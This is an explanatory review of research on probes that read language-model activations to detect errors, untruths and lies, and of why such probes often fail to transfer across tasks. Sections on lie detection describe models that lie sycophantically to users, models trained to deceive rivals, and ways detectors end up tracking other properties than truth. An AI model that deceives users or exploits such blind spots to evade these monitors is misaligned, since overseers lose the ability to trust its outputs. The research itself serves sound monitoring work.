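# Do causally validated error signals in language models generalize better than correlational ones?

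## Internal error detectors and how they are validated

An internal error detector is a classifier that uses a language model's intermediate computations to estimate whether the model's output is wrong. It doesn't need a search engine or a second model, but it does need access to those computations, so in practice it can be used only on models with public weights or by the companies that run private ones. Many detectors are accurate on data similar to their training data, but fewer stay accurate on a different kind of question, a newer version of the model or a reworded prompt, and researchers disagree about why. An error-detection signal is anything measurable inside a model that helps predict whether its output is wrong or untrue, and much of the disagreement is about which signals can be trusted outside the conditions in which they were found.

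### From activations to a score

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. At each token position it holds a long vector of numbers and passes that vector up through a stack of layers. The usual description, which goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), treats this running vector as a shared channel, the residual stream, that every part of the model reads from and writes to. Each layer adds two things to it:

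stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Attention carries information from one token position to another. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that works on each position separately and often retrieves stored facts. Each layer only adds to the stream, so at any depth the stream equals the token's initial encoding plus the outputs of all earlier components, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into probabilities for the next token. The numbers in the stream and in the components that feed it are the model's activations.

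A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that learns to read a property from activations. To build one that predicts errors, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, start from questions with known answers, let the model respond freely and compare each response with the answer key. "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford" gets the label 1, a response with another city gets 0, and refusals drop out. For every response they save the activation vector h at one layer and one token. A linear probe then computes

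estimated chance of a correct answer = σ(w·h + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training adjusts the weights w and the offset b until the estimates fit the labels as well as they can. The language model itself stays as it was. The weights w amount to a direction in the space of activations, and the score rises as h moves along it. A direction along which true and false cases separate is a truth direction. Researchers can also find one without training a classifier, by subtracting the average activation of the false cases from the average of the true ones.

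Most of this research uses linear probes because a more flexible classifier can memorise its training cases or work out the property from other information. John Hewitt and Percy Liang devised a check, described by Belinkov (2021) in *Probing Classifiers*, that trains the same kind of probe on random labels to see how much of its accuracy remains. Researchers also hold back some data for testing. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), for instance, trains on 70 per cent of each dataset and tests on the other 30 per cent. The held-back cases still come from the same dataset, so a good score on them doesn't show how well the probe will work on other data.

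The usual score for an error detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the detector scores a random wrong answer above a random right one. Albert Einstein College of Medicine's *area under roc curve* explains the measure with heart patients, as the share of all pairs of one ill and one healthy person in which the ill person has the higher predicted risk. Two wrong answers and two right ones make four pairs, and a detector that orders three of them correctly has an AUROC of 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. A value below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to score lower than right ones. At 0.2, four pairs in five are in the wrong order. AUROC depends only on order, so it can't be used to decide what score should trigger an alarm.

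An AUROC also means little without a baseline. The one that needs the least computation is output confidence, a score computed from the probabilities that the model gives its own output tokens, without reading activations. When Orgad and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7b-instruct on the trivia collection TriviaQA, their best output-confidence score reached an AUROC of 0.75. A probe on the last token of the response did worse, at 0.71, and only the probe on the answer itself ("Hartford" in the example above) did better, at 0.85. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) proposes a further baseline, a classifier that uses only the wording of the text, because the phrasing in some datasets reveals the labels.

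### Transfer

Transfer is a detector's performance on a task, model or prompt absent from its training. Researchers usually lay it out as a transfer matrix, with one row for each training set and one column for each test set. Here is an invented one, in AUROC:

| Probe trained on | Tested on trivia | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
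| Arithmetic | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Film reviews | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.90 |

The average AUROC is about 0.92 on the diagonal, where training and test data match, but 0.50 off the diagonal, which is chance. The diagonal alone would therefore give a misleading impression of how well the model's activations reveal its errors. The trivia probe, for example, is almost useless for checking arithmetic. The film-review probe scores 0.38 on arithmetic, below chance, because it tends to give correct sums higher error scores. Such reversals are not visible in some published matrices. Orgad and colleagues report the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC, so the 0.38 would appear as 0.62.

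A low entry shows that this particular probe failed to transfer, but the model may still have a signal common to both tasks that training on one dataset missed.

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a detector was trained on and the data it is applied to, and it can come from a new task, model or prompt. After a shift, researchers can either apply the probe with its old weights, called a frozen probe, or refit it on labelled examples from the new condition. If only the refitted probe works, the information is still present in the model's activations, but the old weights no longer detect it.

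### Three tasks called truth detection

Researchers use the term "truth detection" for three tasks with different labels. Suppose a model has stored the fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

In statement judging, a researcher writes a sentence such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia", feeds it to the model and probes the activations at the end of the sentence. The model generates no statement of its own, so the label records only whether the researcher's sentence is true.

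In answer checking, the model writes its own answer to a question, and the label records whether that answer matches the answer key. This requires a separate dataset for each model, because models make different mistakes.

Lie detection looks for a model that outputs what it represents as false, such as one that represents Canberra as Australia's capital but answers "Sydney" because the user insists on it. An answer key cannot supply these labels, since another model may give the same wrong answer because it has stored Sydney as the capital. An answer checker should flag both models, but a lie detector should flag only the first. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) therefore asks a model each question under a neutral prompt and again under pressure to deceive. It measures honesty by comparing the two answers, and accuracy by comparing the neutral answer with the facts.

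A model trained to make false statements may not be lying when it makes them. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) gives the example of a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green. The model might still represent the sky as blue, it might now represent it as green, or it might have learned the reply as a reflex, without representing it as false. A lie detector has something to detect only in the first case.

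Evidence is mixed on whether a detector built for one of these tasks works on another. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, only partly confirmed earlier results from artificial statements and found it still hard to extend them to text the model had generated itself. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that probes for true and false statements performed close to chance on chat models that abandoned their own answer to agree with a user. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), however, probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better on the multiple-choice exam MMLU than probes trained on MMLU itself, in the model Llama 3.1 8B.

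Labels for different properties usually coincide. When a model answers truthfully, the correct answer is also the answer it is about to give, so a probe trained only on such cases cannot distinguish the two. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines this problem. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) separated correctness from the model's own judgement of its answer by collecting right answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed. Directions learned from correctness labels often ranked the endorsed wrong answers higher. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) likewise found lie detectors that tracked obedience to instructions, or the likelihood of a response, when these differed from truth. A probe named for its training labels may therefore detect another property that usually coincides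 with them, and the difference will show when the data shifts so that the two no longer coincide.

### Changing activations instead of reading them

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but Belinkov asks whether the model uses it. The residual stream can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and a probe will detect it just as easily. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore treats probing as a source of hypotheses about how the model works, which researchers must then test by intervening on the computation.

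Ablation removes something and looks for a change in the output. The something can be a whole component, such as a single neuron whose activation the experimenter sets to zero, or a direction. To ablate a direction w, the experimenter subtracts from each activation vector h its part along w:

h_new = h − (h·w / w·w) w

The new vector has no component along w, so a linear probe with weights w would return the same score for every case. If the model's performance now drops, the model was relying on the removed component, unless removing it also damaged something else.

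Steering adds a direction to the model's activations instead of removing one. While the model runs, its activations h are changed to h_new = h + αv, where v is the chosen direction, the size of α sets the strength of the change, and its sign sets whether v is added or subtracted. The direction may come from a probe's weights or from the difference between two average activations. If the model uses a truth direction, adding it should make the model more likely to call a statement true, and subtracting it should make the model less likely to.

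An interchange intervention needs two inputs, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Italy", which the model has to label true or false. The experimenter runs the France sentence, saves one part of the activations, then runs the Italy sentence with that part pasted in. If the output for the Italy sentence changes from false to true, the pasted part carried information that the model uses. The pasted values come from a real run of the model, whereas steering uses a strength that the experimenter picks. Many papers call this activation patching. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) recommends treating the two terms as synonyms, but notes that some authors also use "patching" for ablation or steering.

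All of these methods need a target, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are one way to find candidates. An SAE is a separate network that learns to approximate each activation vector as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary, h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, with nearly all the coefficients z at zero. Training penalises reconstruction errors and, in the standard version, the total size of the coefficients. It uses no labels for right or wrong answers. Each dictionary entry is an SAE feature. After training, researchers look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and guess at its meaning, or pick out features that are more active when the model errs. The guess remains a hypothesis until an intervention supports it, a point that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes about SAE features in general.

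### Two meanings of "causal"

A correlational signal is known only to predict errors, with no evidence that the model uses it. A signal is causally validated if researchers have altered it and the model's output changed in the expected way, by more than it does under control alterations. Controls are needed because almost any large enough disturbance will spoil an answer. For a fair comparison, researchers might push the activations equally far in a random direction, or switch off the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

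Calling a signal "correlational" describes the current evidence, so a later experiment may still find that the model uses it. Causal validation applies only to the model, task and inputs tested. For example, if intervening on a direction flips the model's verdicts on sentences it reads, the direction is validated for judging statements. That experiment doesn't show whether the model also uses the direction when it writes its own answers.

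Even with good controls, calling a signal "causal" can mean either that it produces the error or that it is part of the computation that yields correct answers. As an example of the first, a group of neurons might push a model to name somebody whenever a question asks for a name, whether or not the model has the fact. High activity in these neurons would predict a wrong answer, and switching them off should make wrong answers rarer. An example of the second would be components that retrieve a capital city from the model's stored facts. Weak activity in these components would predict an error, and switching them off should make errors more common.

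Both signals pass an ablation test because ablating either one changes accuracy, but only suppressing the name-pushing neurons can correct errors. The two signals may also transfer differently. A detector that reads the name-pushing neurons should work wherever that fault occurs but miss errors with other causes, such as arithmetic slips. A detector that reads the retrieval components should be informative only on questions that require retrieval. A paper that reports a "causal" error signal without the direction of the effect omits what a user of the detector most needs to know.

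There are four views on whether causally validated signals keep their accuracy under distribution shift better than correlational ones. The first is that detectors mostly learn the task they were trained on, so they fail when the task changes. The second is that models carry a truth signal common to many tasks, which detectors can learn if their training data is varied enough. The third is that signals the model uses should hold up better, because they should persist as long as the model computes its answers in the same way. The fourth is that causal influence and generality are separate properties, so a direction can have a lot of one and little of the other.

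## The view that detectors learn the task they were trained on

A probe can fit its training labels by detecting any property that correlates with them. For example, if a model errs mostly on prompts of one format, a probe can score well by recognising that format. According to the first view, detectors usually get much of their accuracy from such task-specific cues, and lose that accuracy when the task changes. Some researchers conclude only that probes are unsafe to use outside their training data. Others also conclude that models have no general truth signal for a probe to find.

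### Negated statements

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on true and false statements about six subjects, such as animals, cities and chemical elements. They wanted to know whether the probes had learned truth or merely the subject, so they trained on five subjects and tested on the sixth, with good results. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30b, a model with 33 billion parameters. At the last layer their probes were right on 72 to 97 per cent of statements about an unfamiliar subject. Then they turned "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", did the same with other scientific facts, and tested again. These are the accuracies:

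| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Fourth from last | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Eighth from last | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.60 |

About half of the negated statements are true, so guessing would give an accuracy of roughly 0.5. The further training included the affirmative version of every test statement and 550 negated statements about companies, but it raised accuracy only a little above chance.

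Levinstein and Herrmann suggest that such a probe might detect a property such as "true and contains no negation". But a probe for exactly that property would classify every negated statement as false and be right about half the time. An accuracy of 0.37 means that the probes often gave a negated statement the label that was correct for the original, as if the word "not" were missing.

Better training data can remove some of these confusions, but Levinstein and Herrmann doubt it can remove them all. Researchers need statements they can label beyond dispute, and such statements also tend to be widely believed, easy to check online and acceptable to say in public. A probe could detect any of these properties instead of truth, just as an image classifier trained on cows in grass and camels on sand may call a cow on sand a camel. To separate truth from all of these properties, researchers would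 need statements that nobody can label with confidence.

Training without labels ran into a similar problem. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method from Collin Burns and colleagues, uses pairs made of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻. It looks for a probe p that minimises the average over all pairs of

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is small when the two scores add up to 1, and the second is small when one of them is close to 0. A probe for truth would make both terms small, but so would a probe for the word "not". At the last layer, Levinstein and Herrmann's CCS probes gave affirmative statements an average score of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, even after a normalisation step meant to hide the difference. The probes were between 50 and 57 per cent accurate.

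### Output confidence as an explanation of transfer

Orgad and colleagues studied more realistic shifts than negating a sentence, using answers that four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters wrote to questions from ten datasets. Their probes worked well within a dataset. On Mistral-7b-instruct, the probe on the answer itself reached an AUROC of 0.92 both on mathematics and on Winobias, a test of pronouns and gender stereotypes. When they tried each probe on the other nine datasets, most of the results were above the chance level of 0.5, which might suggest that the model has a universal truth signal.

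Orgad and colleagues then compared each result with the AUROC of output confidence on the same test data. On Mistral-7b-instruct's mathematics answers, for example, the lowest raw score that the model gives to any token of the answer has an AUROC of 0.71. If a probe trained on film reviews scored 0.70 on mathematics, it would be 0.01 below a number that the model computes anyway, although 0.70 alone would look like partial transfer. Across the whole transfer matrix, probes rarely did better than output confidence on datasets they weren't trained on.

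The comparison matters in practice because output confidence, unlike a probe, needs no labelled examples. It also offers another explanation of the transfer, that the probe may be detecting low confidence rather than truth. Models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, on many kinds of question, and they compute their output probabilities from information in their late activations. Orgad and colleagues think this explanation likely, but the subtraction doesn't prove it, because two detectors with the same AUROC can catch different errors. A stronger test would be whether the probe and output confidence combined do better than confidence alone.

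Some transfer remained after the subtraction. Probes carried over among datasets that require recalling facts (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and questions about film roles), and among datasets that require common sense. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several "skill-specific" truthfulness mechanisms. Transfer between trivia and mathematics was asymmetric, with the trivia probe carrying over to mathematics. This result doesn't fit their scheme, and they don't explain it.

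### Separate directions for separate tasks

If each skill has its own mechanism, probes for different skills should point in different directions. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, tested this in Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They used seven datasets, which were TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA (general knowledge), SQuAD (reading comprehension), BioASQ (biology), SVAMP (simple arithmetic) and GSM8K (mathematical word problems). The main results come from the last layer of Qwen, at the token that ends the answer. Results were similar for the other models and positions.

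Probes did best on the task they were trained on, and their AUROC fell substantially on most other tasks. The exceptions were tasks with similar subject matter. Probes trained on one of the three general-knowledge datasets also worked on the other two, but probes trained on biology or mathematics didn't work on other subjects.

To compare the directions, Azizian and colleagues computed the cosine similarity of each pair of weight vectors u and v:

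cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

The similarity between two probes' vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Most pairs scored below 0.5, but TriviaQA and Natural Questions scored above 0.7. The more similar two probes were, the less accuracy they lost on each other's tasks. The correlation was 0.59, so similarity accounts for about 35 per cent of the variation in lost accuracy. Ying and colleagues report that a different similarity measure predicts transfer almost perfectly.

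"Orthogonal" is a strong word for these results. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. In Qwen's 3,584-dimensional space, two random directions usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so even 0.2 would indicate that two probes have something in common.

A second comparison used sparse probes, which are trained with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. The penalty drives most weights to zero, so each probe reads only some of the 3,584 coordinates. The sparse probes were as accurate as the ordinary ones. Those for TriviaQA and Natural Questions shared more than 30 per cent of their coordinates, but most pairs shared less than 15 per cent. This low overlap is limited evidence that the probes read different signals, because when several coordinates carry much the same information, sparse training tends to keep one and drop the others. Two probes can therefore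 read the same signal from different coordinates.

More varied training data didn't solve the problem. When Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six tasks and tested it on the seventh, AUROC fell substantially whichever task they left out. They next took the six separate probe directions and looked for the weighted sum that worked best on the seventh task:

θ = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … + α₆θ₆

They chose the weights α using labelled examples from the seventh task, but the result was still worse than a probe trained directly on that task. Finally, they tried a mixture of 16 small neural networks, with a gating layer that routed inputs among them. After training on six tasks, the mixture did no better on the seventh than a linear probe trained on the same data, even when the researchers used the seventh task to choose the mixture's settings.

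A single linear probe trained on all seven tasks, however, was only slightly worse than the seven specialised probes, so one direction can serve many tasks. Azizian and colleagues don't take this as a sign of a shared signal, because adding up the weights of the separate probes worked about as well. Directions that are nearly at right angles interfere little when added, so the joint probe may combine seven separate detectors and fail on an eighth task. Ying and colleagues, who also got strong results from joint training, take theirs as evidence of a general truth direction.

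Azizian and colleagues also asked whether a more cautious threshold could make a probe safe on a new task. They wanted it to approve no more than 30 per cent of wrong answers. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that choose a threshold from labelled cases so that an error rate stays below a limit, provided that new cases resemble the old ones. On tasks absent from training, the results were:

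| Threshold | Wrong answers approved (average) | Wrong answers approved (80th percentile) | Right answers approved (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Standard conformal prediction | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Version for new tasks | 9% | 23% | 24% |

The version for new tasks stayed within the limit but rejected three-quarters of the correct answers. A threshold only sets where to cut the probe's ranking of answers, so it can't help much when that ranking is poor.

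### A shortcut in a hallucination benchmark

The cue that a probe has learned is usually hard to identify. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found one in RAGTruth, a collection of 17,790 model responses in which human annotators marked hallucinations, defined as claims that the supplied text doesn't support. The models answered questions from short passages, summarised news, and described businesses from JSON records of structured data. In one example, the record lists a restaurant as having no WiFi, but the model's description includes "free WiFi".

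Dubanowska and colleagues broke down the results by task. The AUROCs below are for Llama-2 7B. ReDeEP, a leading detector, measures how much the model attends to the supplied text and how much its MLPs change the residual stream. It is based on the hypothesis that hallucinations occur when stored knowledge overrides the text.

| Task | Responses with hallucinations | ReDeEP | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
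| Business descriptions | 86% | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Question answering | 52% | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Summaries | 46% | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| All three together | – | 0.73 | 0.80 |

Both detectors score higher on the pooled data than on any single task. In the pooled data, many of the pairs that AUROC compares consist of a business description with a hallucination and a sound response to another task. A detector can order these pairs correctly just by giving business descriptions higher scores. Dubanowska and colleagues tested a rule that flags every business description and nothing else, regardless of what the response says. It reached an AUROC of 0.71, close to ReDeEP's 0.73. They also trained a linear probe on Llama-2's activations, and it identified the business-description (JSON) task perfectly, so any detector that reads activations could have used this cue.

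The signal that remained within single tasks was modest, with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.69 for the linear probe, and it didn't transfer. When Dubanowska and colleagues applied five detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth to SQuAD, where the model also answers questions from a passage, the AUROCs were between 0.48 and 0.55. ReDeEP is based on a hypothesis about how hallucinations arise and needs no training, but users must tune its settings, and these didn't transfer either. On Llama-3 8B, it scored 0.62 on the Dolly dataset with settings tuned there and 0.50 with settings tuned on RAGTruth.

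The near-random results are good evidence against these detectors as people would deploy them, but weaker evidence about what the activations contain. For most of the detectors, Dubanowska and colleagues used the layer that scored best on the pooled RAGTruth data, which may be one that is good for recognising JSON. At that layer, a linear probe trained and tested on a single task reached only 0.56 to 0.60, so its score had little room to fall.

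### Layers, instructions and reasoning steps

A transfer test between two public datasets changes many things at once, including subject, wording and difficulty. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* varies them more systematically, in four Llama and Gemma models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. The task is to judge whether a statement is true. Some statements are about the locations of cities. The simplest give a single fact ("The city of Paris is in France"), and others are negations, pairs of facts, or counts such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. The remaining statements are sums with one, two or three operations. The single facts, negations and pairs come from earlier work by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, and the researchers created the counts and sums. The figures below are for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers.

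Transfer depended first on the layer. From layer 4 onwards, a probe trained on single city facts was almost perfect on similar statements. But on negated statements its AUROC was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10, meaning it almost always scored false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled negation well. Early layers seem to mix truth with the presence or absence of "not", which later layers separate. Depth can't explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, though, because their probes read roughly the last eight layers of an older model and still failed.

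Instructions also affected how well probes transferred. The researchers put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the truth directions with and without these words were almost at right angles, and probes trained without the words lost much of their accuracy at some layers when tested with them. But when the instruction was present in both training and testing, it improved some transfer between tasks. Probes trained on sums with two operations transferred weakly to simple city facts without an instruction, and reached 0.96 with one. A meaningless prefix of the same length, "Green table running bright", didn't have this effect.

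Probes were more clearly limited by the number of steps needed to reach a verdict. A probe trained on counts over two cities was nearly perfect on its own task but scored 0.57 on counts over five. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the two-city probe had missed information that was there. Further tests showed that the drop occurred at three cities. With only two, the model can check each city separately and doesn't need to count. Arithmetic showed the same pattern, where a probe trained on two operations stayed below 0.65 on three.

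Length may explain part of the decline, because statements with more steps are also longer. The researchers also didn't check whether the models could judge the harder statements correctly. With the "Is the following correct?" instruction, even a probe trained on three-operation sums reached only 0.59 on such sums, possibly because the model hadn't computed the answer.

One result from the same experiments is some evidence against the view that probes learn only the task they were trained on. Without any instruction, a probe trained on one-operation sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the simple city statements at layer 25. Sums and sentences about cities share almost no wording, so a cue in the wording is unlikely to explain this result.

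### Whether failed transfer rules out a shared signal

A probe trained on one task is unsafe to use on another until someone has tested it there with labelled cases. The evidence for this is strong, since the failures recur across research groups, models and types of question. But it covers only correlational signals, because the researchers chose their linear probes for how well they predicted labels rather than selecting directions that the model had been shown to use.

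The failures don't establish that models lack a shared truth signal. If a cue such as prompt format helps separate the training cases, the probe will rely on it even when a general truth signal is also present, so the probe is likely to transfer poorly either way.

Von Klinski and colleagues show that a probe's performance can depend heavily on its training data. On Llama 3.3 70B, each of eight earlier probes failed at least one of three tests that set truth against another property. One, trained on simple facts, scored 0.105 on a test in which the right answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeyed it. They trained a new linear probe on similar facts and on questions that the model had been told to answer wrongly. The new probe scored 1.00 on the same test, though success was likely because the test closely resembles the added questions. The new probe also did better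 than the older one, 0.976 against 0.885, on answers to questions put to role-played characters such as a flat-earther, although its training data included no such answers.

This evidence concerns statements that contradict what the model normally says, and it may not extend to questions the model can't answer. Passing a set of such tests also doesn't guarantee transfer. On Gemma 4 31B, Cooney and colleagues' lie detector was nearly perfect on all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests, but it scored 0.171 on the role-played characters when true and false answers followed the same character prompt. Some other property, which nobody has yet identified, must have caused the low score.

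## The view that models carry a shared truth signal

According to the second view, models have a general truth signal, but a probe trained on one narrow task mixes it with cues specific to that task. Its proponents expect varied training data to help, because a cue that works on one dataset will mislead the probe on others.

### Negation and the two-dimensional truth subspace

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler made an early version of the argument in *Truth is Universal* (2024), where they explained why probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. They found that true and false statements separate along two directions in LLaMA3-8B, LLaMA2-13B and Gemma-7B. The general direction, t_G, points from false to true for all statements. The polarity direction, t_P, points from false to true for affirmative statements but from true to false for negated ones.

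Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, repeated the analysis on the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B and computed both directions from simple averages. Let t_A be the average activation of true affirmative statements minus that of false ones, and t_N the same difference for negated statements. Then, apart from a choice of scale,

t_G = (t_A + t_N) / 2 and t_P = (t_A − t_N) / 2

so that t_A = t_G + t_P and t_N = t_G − t_P. A probe that has seen only affirmative statements will point roughly along t_A. On negated statements, the average score of the true ones minus that of the false ones is then

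t_A · t_N = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_P is longer than t_G, this number is negative and the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the cosine between t_A and t_N was −0.415. The affirmative direction, t_A, had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, where t_G reached 0.954. The same mechanism could explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did worse than chance on negated facts.

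The score of 0.954 shows that one direction can work for both affirmative and negated statements. Vicidomini computed t_G from both kinds of statement, though about other facts, so the score isn't evidence that a probe can generalize to a kind absent from its training data.

Bürger and colleagues trained their classifier on simple statements and then tested it on lies that a model told in more realistic scenarios. The reported accuracy on these lies differs between versions of the work, with 82 per cent in their conference abstract, 94 per cent in the abstract of *Truth is Universal* in the published proceedings, and 95 per cent in a summary on the Alignment Forum, where ordinary logistic regression scored 79 per cent. In the forum discussion of *Truth is Universal*, a reader asked whether t_G might be a combination of other features that would no longer occur together in, say, French text.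 The reply was that this was possible, since nobody can test every distribution shift.

The same problem arises with lying. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Gemma-2-9B plays a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and rewards train the model to tell an ally the bit and a rival the opposite. With an ally, the rewarded answer is always the true bit, and a probe trained only on those conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained the bit. However, this second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may only have read a copy of the bit from the prompt.

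### Training on many datasets

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, tested on a much larger scale whether variety helps. They first trained a probe only on LLaMA2-7b-chat's activations for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The probe was 82 per cent accurate on TruthfulQA but averaged only 54 per cent on eight other datasets, where guessing would give 50. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 63 per cent on those eight.

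They then trained probes on 41 datasets from 14 tasks and tested them on the same eight datasets. These eight come from three tasks not used in training: short factual questions, summarisation and sentence completion. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Method | LLaMA2-7b-chat | LLaMA2-13b-chat | Mistral-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 64.8 | 72.7 | 59.1 |
| Probability of the answer | 60.9 | 66.1 | 64.3 |
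| Logistic regression probe | 69.2 | 72.6 | 72.2 |
| Difference-of-averages probe | 70.5 | 73.9 | 77.1 |

Accuracy generally rose with the number of training tasks, but ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. This fits the second view, since more examples of the same task don't reveal which cues are specific to it.

The gain over the better baseline was 13 points for Mistral-7b but only about 1 point for LLaMA2-13b-chat. Task-specific information still helped. When Liu and colleagues added training examples from the test datasets, the logistic regression probe for LLaMA2-7b-chat rose from 69 to 79 per cent.

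Another complication is that most of the wrong answers weren't the model's own. Liu and colleagues took them from multiple-choice options or, for many datasets with only one reference answer, had GPT-4 write them. A probe might therefore learn to recognise GPT-4's writing, and that cue would carry over to new tasks. Their probes also use activations from selected attention heads across many layers, so even a successful probe doesn't show that the residual stream has a single truth direction.

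### Larger and more capable models

Some models may have no consistent truth direction to find. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* repeated the negation test on eight Llama models, training probes on affirmative statements about six subjects and testing them on the negated versions. The number of subjects on which the probes transferred rose with the capability of the model:

| Model | Subjects with successful transfer |
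|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

Four kinds of probe gave similar results on the more capable models, which suggests that the earlier failures were due more to the model than to the probing method. But the researchers counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a probe could meet this standard and still be useless as a detector.

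There is other evidence that truth becomes easier to read as models grow. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on up to a million labelled examples, in pairs such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same sentence with "Marine Corps". They measured error as one minus AUROC. Across seven Qwen2.5 models, it fell from 0.18 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 at 72 billion, roughly following

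error = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Each doubling in size cut the error by about 14 per cent. Wu and Wei's test statements came from the same dataset as the training statements, however, so the result concerns how clearly a model represents truth rather than how well a probe transfers.

According to a comment on the LessWrong post *How well do truth probes generalise*, truth probes seemed to transfer better in larger Llama-2 models, across sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The suggested reason is that small models mostly represent surface features of a text, while larger ones build more general abstractions on top of them. Something similar may happen between the early and middle layers of one model. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) compared truth directions for statements with and without added context in four models.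 The two directions were roughly at right angles in early layers and converged in the middle ones.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Size alone doesn't guarantee transfer, as Ying and colleagues found in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They built datasets for five kinds of truth:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical ("If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C")
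- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical (whether an action is generally considered wrong)

They varied how they made the false statements, sometimes adding "not" and sometimes changing a number or a name, so that no single word would reveal the label. Probes trained on any one of the five kinds of statement worked well on the other four. A probe trained on definitions, for example, had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts.

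Two further datasets concern lying. For sycophantic lying, Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions and recorded its answers. They then repeated each question with a biography of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they labelled the response a lie. For the honest comparison, they used the same question and biography, but the user preferred the model's original answer.

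The prompt for expectation-inverted lying was "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". The user expects false statements, so a true statement counts as a lie.

Probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored only about 0.55 on both sorts of lying. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. The labels partly explain this low score, because a probe that learned to treat true statements as lies would rank ordinary statements backwards.

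Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the datasets together, along with three earlier tests of deception. It did about as well on each dataset as the best probe trained on a single one. They conclude that narrow training had missed a general direction. To score well everywhere, that direction has to rank true statements above false ones under a neutral prompt and below them under the dishonest prompt. It must therefore depend at least partly on whether a statement is honest in its context, not just on whether it is literally true.

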